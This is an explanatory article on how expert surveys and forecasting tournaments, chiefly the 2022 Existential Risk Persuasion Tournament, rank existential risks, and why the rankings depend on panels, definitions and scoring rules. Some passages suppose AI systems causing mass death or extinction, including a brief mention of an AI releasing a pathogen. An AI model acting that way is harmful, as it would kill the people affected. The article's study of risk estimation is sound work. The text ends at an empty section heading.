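# How expert panels rank existential risks by probability, and why the rankings depend on modelling assumptions

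## What these rankings are and how they began

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A ranking of existential risks orders threats by how likely each is to cause such an outcome before a given date. The term is broader than extinction because it includes futures that people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a worldwide tyranny without end. "Global catastrophe" is broader still. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, used the phrase for risks that "seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale", which would include a war that killed a tenth of all people.

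Each ranking lists hazards such as nuclear war, artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens. Most of the probabilities are people's estimates, while others come from mathematical models. Organisers collect estimates from specialists through a structured procedure called expert elicitation, and some also recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within about two years. Such lists now reach a wide public. Dockrill (2026) reported in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that in October 2026 a Lancet Commission singled out 17 threats to health and judged that two had "extinction potential".

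A ranking can be useful even when the probability estimates behind it are poor. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, pointed out that an insurer needs the probability itself, while a government deciding where to act first may need only to know which of two catastrophes is more likely. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, but errors that affect some hazards more than others can change it. Such errors are likely because the evidence varies so much between the hazards on these lists.

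### What the probabilities mean

Statisticians use the word probability in two senses. In the frequentist sense, it is the rate at which something happens over many repetitions, such as how often houses burn, which insurers know from the fires that occur every year. In the Bayesian sense, it is a degree of belief, which a person holds before seeing the evidence and then revises using Bayes' theorem. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no observed frequency of human extinction. A specialist who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity by 2100 is therefore expressing a degree of belief, based on what he or she knows.

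Degrees of belief can be reasonable or unreasonable. In most sciences the initial estimate hardly matters because the evidence soon outweighs it, but it does matter for existential risks. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both then learn something that is twice as likely to be true if the disaster is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the first should move to about 18% and the second to about 0.2%. Although they agree on the evidence, their estimates still differ by a factor of about 90. Historical evidence is of limited use in narrowing this gap, partly because nobody would have survived to record an event that ended humanity.

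Forecasters usually earn trust through their scores. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction by 2100 until that year, and if extinction occurs, nobody will be alive to score them. Survival would reveal little about who forecast better. A forecaster who had said 5% would score 0.0025 and one who had said 0.05% would score 0.00000025, both close to perfect, although their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. Betting has a similar problem because a bet on extinction cannot pay out, and the forecasting site Metaculus could only ask its users to answer its extinction question in good faith.

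Readers cannot check a ranking of existential risks against events, and a forecaster's good record on other questions is only a limited substitute. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, noted that superforecasters' accuracy dropped markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead, and that there is no obvious way to find out how well short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Readers can, however, check how a ranking's makers built it.

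### How organisers make a ranking

The work goes through the same steps almost every time, and a choice at any one of them can change the order.

1. The organisers choose a panel. People who think a danger is negligible seldom travel to a conference about it, so the choice of where to recruit is already a choice about the answers.
2. They define the outcome, the deadline and the hazards. A hazard that is missing from the list cannot take a place on it, and a hazard that the organisers split in two may drop down it.
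3. They put the question. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a paper published in 2024, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome ran from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.
4. They combine the answers into one number, often the median, which is the middle answer when all are lined up. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, recorded that in July 2019 the median on Metaculus for extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%.
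5. They may add the results of hazard models, which are mathematical or simulation models of a single hazard. Two teams that applied the same simple model to laboratory leaks of altered influenza viruses arrived at risks more than seven orders of magnitude apart.
6. They sort the hazards. Single numbers sort easily and ranges do not. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence, and whoever ranks that hazard has to pick a point in the range.
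7. They publish, and in doing so decide how to round, whether to show ties and how much of the disagreement to print.

### From single guesses to the 2008 survey

Modern estimates of existential risk at first combined all dangers into a single figure instead of ranking them, and the figures were hard to compare. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie wrote that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the danger at 25% or more, with no time limit. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Aird converted such figures to a common period by assuming a constant yearly risk, which gives a risk per century of about 7% for Leslie and 51% for Rees. Even the converted figures measure different things, because Leslie's concerns human extinction and Rees's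 concerns the fall of civilisation, which humanity could survive.

Some numbers in circulation were working assumptions rather than forecasts. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century. Stern needed the figure to decide how heavily to discount the welfare of future people. Rowe and Beard class it as meant mainly to secure agreement and only secondarily to predict.

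In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. According to *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Reason's dispatch from the event, Bostrom, then the institute's director, thought it might be the first conference to cover the full range of these risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire circulated among the participants. For each of eight hazards, respondents gave their best guess at the chance of a disaster before 2100 at three levels of severity. The table below lists the medians, ordered by the estimated chance of extinction.

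| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
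| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology, at the head of the table, is the still hypothetical building of machines atom by atom.

The ranking depends heavily on the death toll being considered. At a million deaths, natural pandemics rank second and superintelligent AI ranks seventh out of eight. At extinction, AI shares first place and natural pandemics rank seventh. The same people gave both sets of estimates on the same day, so only the death toll differed. The median for AI is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to go on to kill everyone. The median for natural pandemics is a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. Much of the extinction ranking therefore depends on beliefs about how disasters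 end, for which there is the least historical evidence.

The eight hazards also overlap, since the third row, wars, includes the fifth, nuclear wars. Even with this overlap, the extinction medians add up to only 17.58%, less than the 19% that respondents gave for all risks together. The totals can differ because medians need not add up and respondents may have had other dangers in mind. Several wrote in climate disasters, totalitarian world government or asteroid impacts, which have no rank because they were not on the printed list.

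The survey's results don't deserve much weight, and its report advises readers to take them "with a grain of salt". The report doesn't say how many people answered, so readers can't tell whether the gap between 5% for AI and 4% for war is meaningful. It also leaves out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. Counting those as zeros would lower the medians, especially for the hazards people skipped most often. The report names two biases as well. Unpacking bias is the tendency to give a danger more probability once its parts are spelled out, and the availability heuristic is the habit of judging things likely because they come easily to mind. Three days of lectures on catastrophe would strengthen both. Still, few groups in 2008 had spent longer thinking about the whole range of hazards.

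Readers still drew conclusions from the list. An article that the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, ran that September described worries about extinction as dominated by the misuse of new technologies. That description fits the entries on nanotechnology weapons and an engineered pandemic better than the one on AI, which covered deaths caused by a superintelligent machine whether or not anyone had misused it.

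Later work reused these figures. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published a report for the Global Challenges Foundation on twelve risks, drawing on the literature and on two workshops, one with risk specialists in Oxford and one with people from finance in London. They gave probabilities for "infinite impact", meaning a collapse of civilisation without recovery or the end of all human life. Rowe and Beard, who listed the estimates with their stated sources, show 0.01% for climate change, 0.005% for nuclear war, 0.00013% for an asteroid and 0.00003% for a supervolcano. The estimate for AI was 0–10%, a range wide enough to rank it anywhere from first to last. Its stated sources were the 2008 survey and a blog post, and the only stated source for "unknown consequences" was the 2008 survey, so any agreement between the 2015 and 2008 lists is partly the result of reusing the same figures.

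Copying also introduces errors. Rowe and Beard give the 2015 figure for synthetic biology as 0.01%, which would rank it above nuclear war, while Aird gives 0.0001%, which would rank it below asteroids. At least one of them must have copied the figure incorrectly.

### What lies behind the numbers

By the end of the 2010s there were enough estimates to study how people had made them. Beard and colleagues collected 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use by small research groups and usefulness to policy. They found no best method, and each scored low on at least one criterion. Three did well overall but are hard to carry out: Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a probability on every link; adaptations of large scientific models, such as those of the climate; and structured elicitation, in which experts see one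 another's reasons and may revise their answers. Plain opinion surveys like the one in Oxford got a medium grade for rigour and a low one for handling uncertainty.

They also showed how averaging can mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 1%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives an overall risk of 25%. Multiplying each expert's own two estimates first gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Both procedures are defensible, and the choice between them could move AI several places in the ranking.

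They found that about 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Estimates for asteroids and volcanoes came largely from physical records. A list that covers all of these hazards therefore mixes measurements with opinions, and the hazards with the thinnest evidence tend to be at the top and those with the best evidence at the bottom.

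Asteroids are the best-documented case. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of those wider than a kilometre, and the chance that one of that size will strike in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. The record for volcanoes is less precise. Rougier and colleagues estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the length of time the genus *Homo* has survived to estimate that all natural hazards together carry a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. Even this figure assumes that a modern society dependent on long supply chains is no more fragile than bands of hunters.

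The physics of nuclear war and climate change is well studied, but how their physical effects could lead to human extinction is less well understood. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, whereas Reisner and colleagues had modelled a smaller spread of soot and milder effects. Neither result amounts to extinction. Climate scientists have narrowed their estimate of the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would cause to a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. This makes the worst cases less likely, but Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have barely explored what those cases would do to societies.

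Pandemic risk comes from natural diseases and engineered pathogens. There is no credible account of how a natural disease alone could kill every human being. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged that engineered pathogens were extremely unlikely to cause extinction, while in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord, in his own list, put the risk of existential catastrophe from them at 1 in 30 over a century. An AI catastrophe has no past record and no accepted model, so AI's place in the rankings rests on argument and expert judgement. That does not make the judgement wrong, but a change of panel can shift AI's rank in a way that it cannot shift the rank of asteroids.

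Beard and colleagues considered only the probability of a catastrophe, not its severity. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that the two cannot be separated, because the probability depends on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The columns of the 2008 table support his point.

Beard and colleagues clearly recommended that the field make far more use of structured elicitation. They knew of no study that had used the Delphi method to quantify existential risk. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's reasons after each one. Superforecasters had estimated the chance of a nuclear war but not of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament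 (XPT).

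## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger began planning the XPT in the summer of 2021. Tetlock, a psychologist, had identified the superforecasters in earlier tournaments, and Karger was an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Ord had recently published his list, and the COVID-19 pandemic had drawn attention to existential risks. Karger said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that he and Tetlock had found no systematic survey of many people about many hazards. XPT participants would spend four months assessing the same hazards under the same definitions.

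### Who took part

The organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. They offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how much they contributed and how accurate their forecasts were. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publication records and work histories to separate experts from other applicants. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the final panel had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's other forum posts, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

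Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were willing to take part rather than a random draw from a defined profession. Only about ten specialized in nuclear risk, and more specialized in AI than in climate change because more of the questions concerned AI. According to the full report, as quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many effective altruists regard existential risk as one of the world's most important problems, so the experts' median estimates may be higher than those of their professions as a whole.

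Selection may also have worked in the other direction. Karger suggested that the most worried specialists might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' median is higher than it would have been with full turnout.

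### From the first forecast to the last

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

The forecasting had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

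At every stage participants wrote rationales for their forecasts. According to Williams, each team combined these into a wiki that gave the strongest argument for the team's median, the arguments for higher and lower figures that members found plausible, and the points still disputed. Participants wrote more than five million words in all. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

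Like the Delphi method, the XPT had repeated rounds and shared reasons, but XPT participants debated each other directly and could win money for debating well.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For the shorter-run questions, the organisers put money in escrow to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They calculated these bonuses with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Answering 10% or 30% instead raises the expected score to 0.17, which is worse.

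For the long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, because a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. Each participant gave a personal forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. Only the last two counted towards the reward.

The example below uses two invented participants and the tournament's final median forecasts for extinction by AI before 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The score is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

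| | Own forecast | Prediction for experts | Prediction for superforecasters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1² + 0.62² = 1.38 |
| Participant B | 0.5% | 8% | 0.3% | 5² + 0.08² = 25.01 |

Participant A wins easily because B badly overestimated how worried the experts were. A wins despite a personal forecast far above both medians. Whether AI causes extinction does not affect either score.

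Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why a contest in guessing opinions might still produce good forecasts. In their basic version, the organisers assign highly accurate forecasters at random to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If one team expects the other to study the question carefully and report its best estimate, it can do no better than to do the same. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing their answer alone. But there are other equilibria. The teams could agree in advance to answer 50%, or each could make a lazy guess because it expects the other to. The organisers have to set the rules so that these strategies are impractical or unattractive.

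The method also depends on whose answers people predict. Karger gave the example of predicting how a passer-by in New York would answer a difficult question, where a sensible prediction might be 50%, whatever the truth. Predicting superforecasters seems to work better. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and colleagues paid 500 people for accuracy, paid 500 for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave 500 no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. But the questions resolved quickly, and superforecasters have a known record on short-term questions.

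Reciprocal scoring can reward effort, an understanding of other people's arguments, and knowledge that a careful group is likely to share, but not being right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose a participant discovers a flaw in the usual reasoning about a hazard and concludes that the risk is 10%, but expects everyone else to say 1%. The participant would score best by predicting 1%, because the method rewards matching the group's answer even when the whole group is mistaken.

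Squared errors are also a problem for ranking small risks, because a prediction can be wrong by a large factor and barely affect the score. A participant who predicted 0.01% for the superforecasters' median in the example would be wrong by a factor of 38 but would add only 0.14 to the score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recognised that one challenge for such tournaments is choosing scoring rules that encourage fine distinctions between very small probabilities.

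The XPT's published medians come mainly from participants' personal forecasts, which carried no accuracy bonus on the long-run questions. Participants also predicted other people's answers as a separate measure of skill, and those who predicted them well tended to give lower probabilities of disaster.

### What the two groups answered

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of all people die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the human population below 5,000. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

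| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

Experts were more worried than superforecasters about most hazards, but the two groups agreed about natural ones such as asteroids. This agreement counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply give higher probabilities for everything, and suggests that the groups differ most where there is the least historical evidence.

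Whether the experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gap is more than five times as large for AI (2.62 points) as for nuclear war (0.48 points). As a ratio, it is almost the same, since the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Karger pointed out that the ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm a disaster would do, while the difference in points matters to someone who wants to bring the total risk below a fixed limit.

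Of these three hazards, both groups ranked AI first, nuclear war second and natural causes last, and both thought extinction by AI was about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. A government would therefore get the same ranking from either group, but very different estimates of how likely each hazard is to cause extinction.

The numbers themselves are less reliable. Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates. The confidence intervals can also mislead. For the superforecasters' median on total extinction risk, the top of the 95% interval is only about twice the bottom. One commenter on the announcement explained that the interval shows how precisely the tournament measured the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was.

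### Why the pathogen figures are different

Engineered pathogens are near the top of many lists of existential risks, but the organisers left them out of the main tournament because of information hazards. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, a detailed discussion of how a pathogen might kill everyone could help someone who wanted to make such a pathogen. According to Williams, participants instead answered questions about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey at the beginning and end of the tournament, and the institute published the answers given at the end.

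The XPT's list of hazards combines estimates made in two ways. For AI and nuclear war, participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote rationales and had several chances to revise. They gave their pathogen estimates in a one-off closing survey, without debating them. Some participants skipped that survey, so the two sets of estimates also come from slightly different groups. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median for extinction by AI was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters in the tournament.

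The difference in method matters because the ranking of pathogens is disputed. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord ranked the two hazards in the opposite order, judging engineered pathogens about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. This reversal surprised readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. It may be partly due to Ord's broader outcome, since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction.

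Changes in the forecasts during the tournament give a rough guide to how much a full debate might have changed them. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell by half, and the superforecasters' fell by about a quarter. If debate had doubled the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens, it would still have been well below their figure for nuclear war. But the figures may be uncertain by more than a factor of two, since a parallel survey of the public found that asking the question differently could change answers by several orders of magnitude.

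A smaller effect would be enough to change some of the other comparisons. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, while biorisk experts gave 0.85%. This was the only pathogen question on which superforecasters gave the higher median, and the gap is too small to show which group sees more danger.

### Why few minds changed

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the two groups' views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (International Journal of Forecasting) that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds.

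Forecasts of extinction by AI moved more than most. Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even this movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was statistically significant only if one treated the forecasts as independent, which they were not after months of discussion, and that news during the tournament might have influenced people. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can change when people leave even if nobody revises a forecast. For example, if five experts say 10%, 8%, 6%, 2% and 1%, the median falls from 6% to 2% when the two most worried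 leave. Karger considered the dropouts a serious problem for measuring persuasion but a minor one for the final medians, because those who stayed had changed their forecasts so little.

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the institute's original report in the summer of 2024, the first being *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). After the journal article appeared, The Unjournal asked the AI model Claude to compare the two versions. Claude judged that some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the authors had not acted on several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal added that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong, or the suggested changes unwarranted. Still, the request for more statistics was reasonable, because some of the study's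 medians came from very few people. With ten nuclear specialists, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth ranked answers, so two people can largely decide it.

Participants and organisers mostly blamed the format at first. Discussion took place in written comments on a website, calls were not required, and nobody steered arguments towards the main point of disagreement. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. That participant's teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one type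 of exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that it was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither made further progress.

The institute tested this explanation in a follow-up study on AI. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned, and had them work together for about eight weeks, with video calls and visiting experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 30. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 began at 0.1% and the concerned group's at 25%, and both moved very little. Karger concluded that lack of engagement was not the main reason for the disagreement. More time might have helped, but most surveys could not ask experts for anywhere near 80 hours.

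The groups also agreed on more than their extinction forecasts suggest. In the XPT, experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. They differed much more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. They also disagreed about whether developers could make AI systems act in line with human values, and whether people would use systems they knew to be risky. In the follow-up study, much of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group about this century was about timing. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

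In the 2025 article, Karger and colleagues proposed a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They argued that it would be puzzling in Bayesians weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

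The pattern of long-run and short-run forecasts has another possible explanation. Karger noted in the interview that someone who expects AI to advance exponentially and someone who expects it to level off may make nearly the same predictions for the next two years. Both could be reasoning well. Disagreement after a long debate also doesn't prove that anyone is irrational when the two sides started so far apart. The second finding is harder to explain away because it concerns a mistake that the organisers could check. People who thought that others shared their fears had less reason to doubt those fears. But the most worried participants could be right about AI even if they misjudged other people's opinions.

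Short-run results have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their beliefs about existential risk.

### Why people who feared one hazard feared the others

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. Karger offered several explanations. People may hold a general view about how fragile or resilient the world is, which affects how they judge every risk. One risk may increase others, as when better AI makes it easier to develop a biological weapon. Or some people may be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Karger said the tournament could not distinguish a general mood from a reasoned belief that the risks are connected.

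A commenter on the announcement suggested that experts who volunteer to spend months debating existential risk are likely to be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that anxious people may be more inclined to see the world as dangerous. The commenter proposed giving all participants a standard personality test, which would be an easy way to check.

The correlation matters less for a ranking when the same people rate every hazard. If a pessimist multiplies all the probabilities by ten, their order stays the same. The XPT's superforecasters rated all the hazards, but the expert medians came from different groups, with AI specialists supplying the figure for AI and nuclear specialists the figure for nuclear war. Differences in pessimism between these groups can therefore change the order of the experts' list.

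Suppose that everyone considers two hazards equally likely, but optimists give each a probability of 0.1% and pessimists give each 2%. If the panel of ten specialists for the first hazard includes six pessimists and the panel of ten for the second includes four, the medians will be 2% and 0.1%. The first hazard will appear twenty times as likely as the second, although every panellist considers them equally likely. Replacing two pessimists on the first panel with optimists, and two optimists on the second with pessimists, would reverse the order.

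## Whose judgement is counted

Toby Ord and the XPT's superforecasters both ranked AI first but disagreed about second place. Ord, a philosopher, gave his own degrees of belief for the century to 2120 in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared his list with the superforecasters' medians. The table below adds the medians of the XPT's specialists, with AI experts answering about AI, biorisk experts about pathogens and nuclear experts about nuclear war.

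| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Ord's figure for nuclear war is only about a third higher than the superforecasters', but his figure for AI is 26 times as high and his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times as high. If Ord were simply more pessimistic, he would have raised every estimate by the same factor and left the order unchanged. Ord thought AI was a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to bring disaster, while the superforecasters thought it was five times as likely. This contradicts Hadshar's claim that they agreed on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural hazards, at least for AI and nuclear war.

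### Separating the people from the question

The two lists differ in their dates and outcomes as well as their authors. The difference in dates matters little. If the yearly risk is constant, ending Ord's 100-year period at 2100 lowers the risk from engineered pathogens from 3.3% to about 2.7% and the risk from nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.08%, so the risk from pathogens is still about 33 times as high.

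The outcome being estimated could matter more, because Ord was estimating "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which people might survive. Suppose this difference explained the whole reversal, and Ord agreed with the superforecasters that nuclear war was seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to kill everyone. Even if all of Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war meant extinction, the probability of extinction from a pathogen would be only about 0.014%, out of his total pathogen estimate of 3.3%. More than 99% of that estimate would have to come from disasters that people survive but that destroy humanity's long-term potential.

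That is hard to believe, since nuclear war seems at least as likely as a pandemic to leave survivors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in the Arctic tundra or on isolated Pacific islands. Counting outcomes short of extinction should therefore have raised nuclear war in Ord's ranking at least as much as it raised pathogens.

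The specialists' column is better evidence that the choice of judges affects the ranking. The specialists estimated the same outcome by the same date as the superforecasters, yet their order matches Ord's. The superforecasters rated engineered pathogens about a seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause that outcome, while the specialists rated them almost twice as likely, a 13-fold difference. Ord's ratio is 18 times the specialists'. That gap reflects both his personal views and the broader outcome he considered, and no published figures separate the two.

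The specialists' ranking of pathogens above nuclear war is fragile, though. Only seven biorisk experts completed the closing survey that supplied the pathogen figures, so their median is one person's answer. Williams wrote that every type of expert group considered biological risk the least likely of the three man-made hazards to cause extinction, which conflicts with the medians of 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. The superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen also shifted, falling roughly tenfold between the opening and closing surveys. It must have started near 0.1%, about the same as their final median for nuclear war.

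AI and nuclear war make a cleaner comparison, because participants debated both hazards for months. Superforecasters estimated a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, and a 2.13% chance that AI would. Nuclear experts estimated 8% for nuclear war, and AI experts estimated 12% for AI. The superforecasters' estimates put nuclear war first and the experts' estimates put AI first, even though the definition, date and procedure were the same.

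The gap over AI also persists when both sides estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, as Ord does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants gave 20% and the sceptics 0.12%. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between two ordinary panels, but a difference in definitions cannot explain it.

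### Disagreement grows with the death toll

XPT specialists and superforecasters gave similar answers about smaller disasters, but their estimates differed more for larger ones. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the specialists' median was.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
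| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of people by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

Only four nuclear experts answered the question in the top row, but the pattern is the same for both hazards. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the groups disagreed less about whether a nuclear war would happen than about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. The choice of panel therefore matters more for ranking risks of extinction than for ranking risks of smaller disasters.

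The biorisk experts expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory leaks than the superforecasters did, and fewer biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, yet they thought extinction from pathogens a hundred times as likely. Williams offered two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of the ways extinction could happen. Or the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the second is right, part of the biorisk experts' 1% may describe the same events that AI experts counted as extinction by AI.

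### Who gets onto a panel

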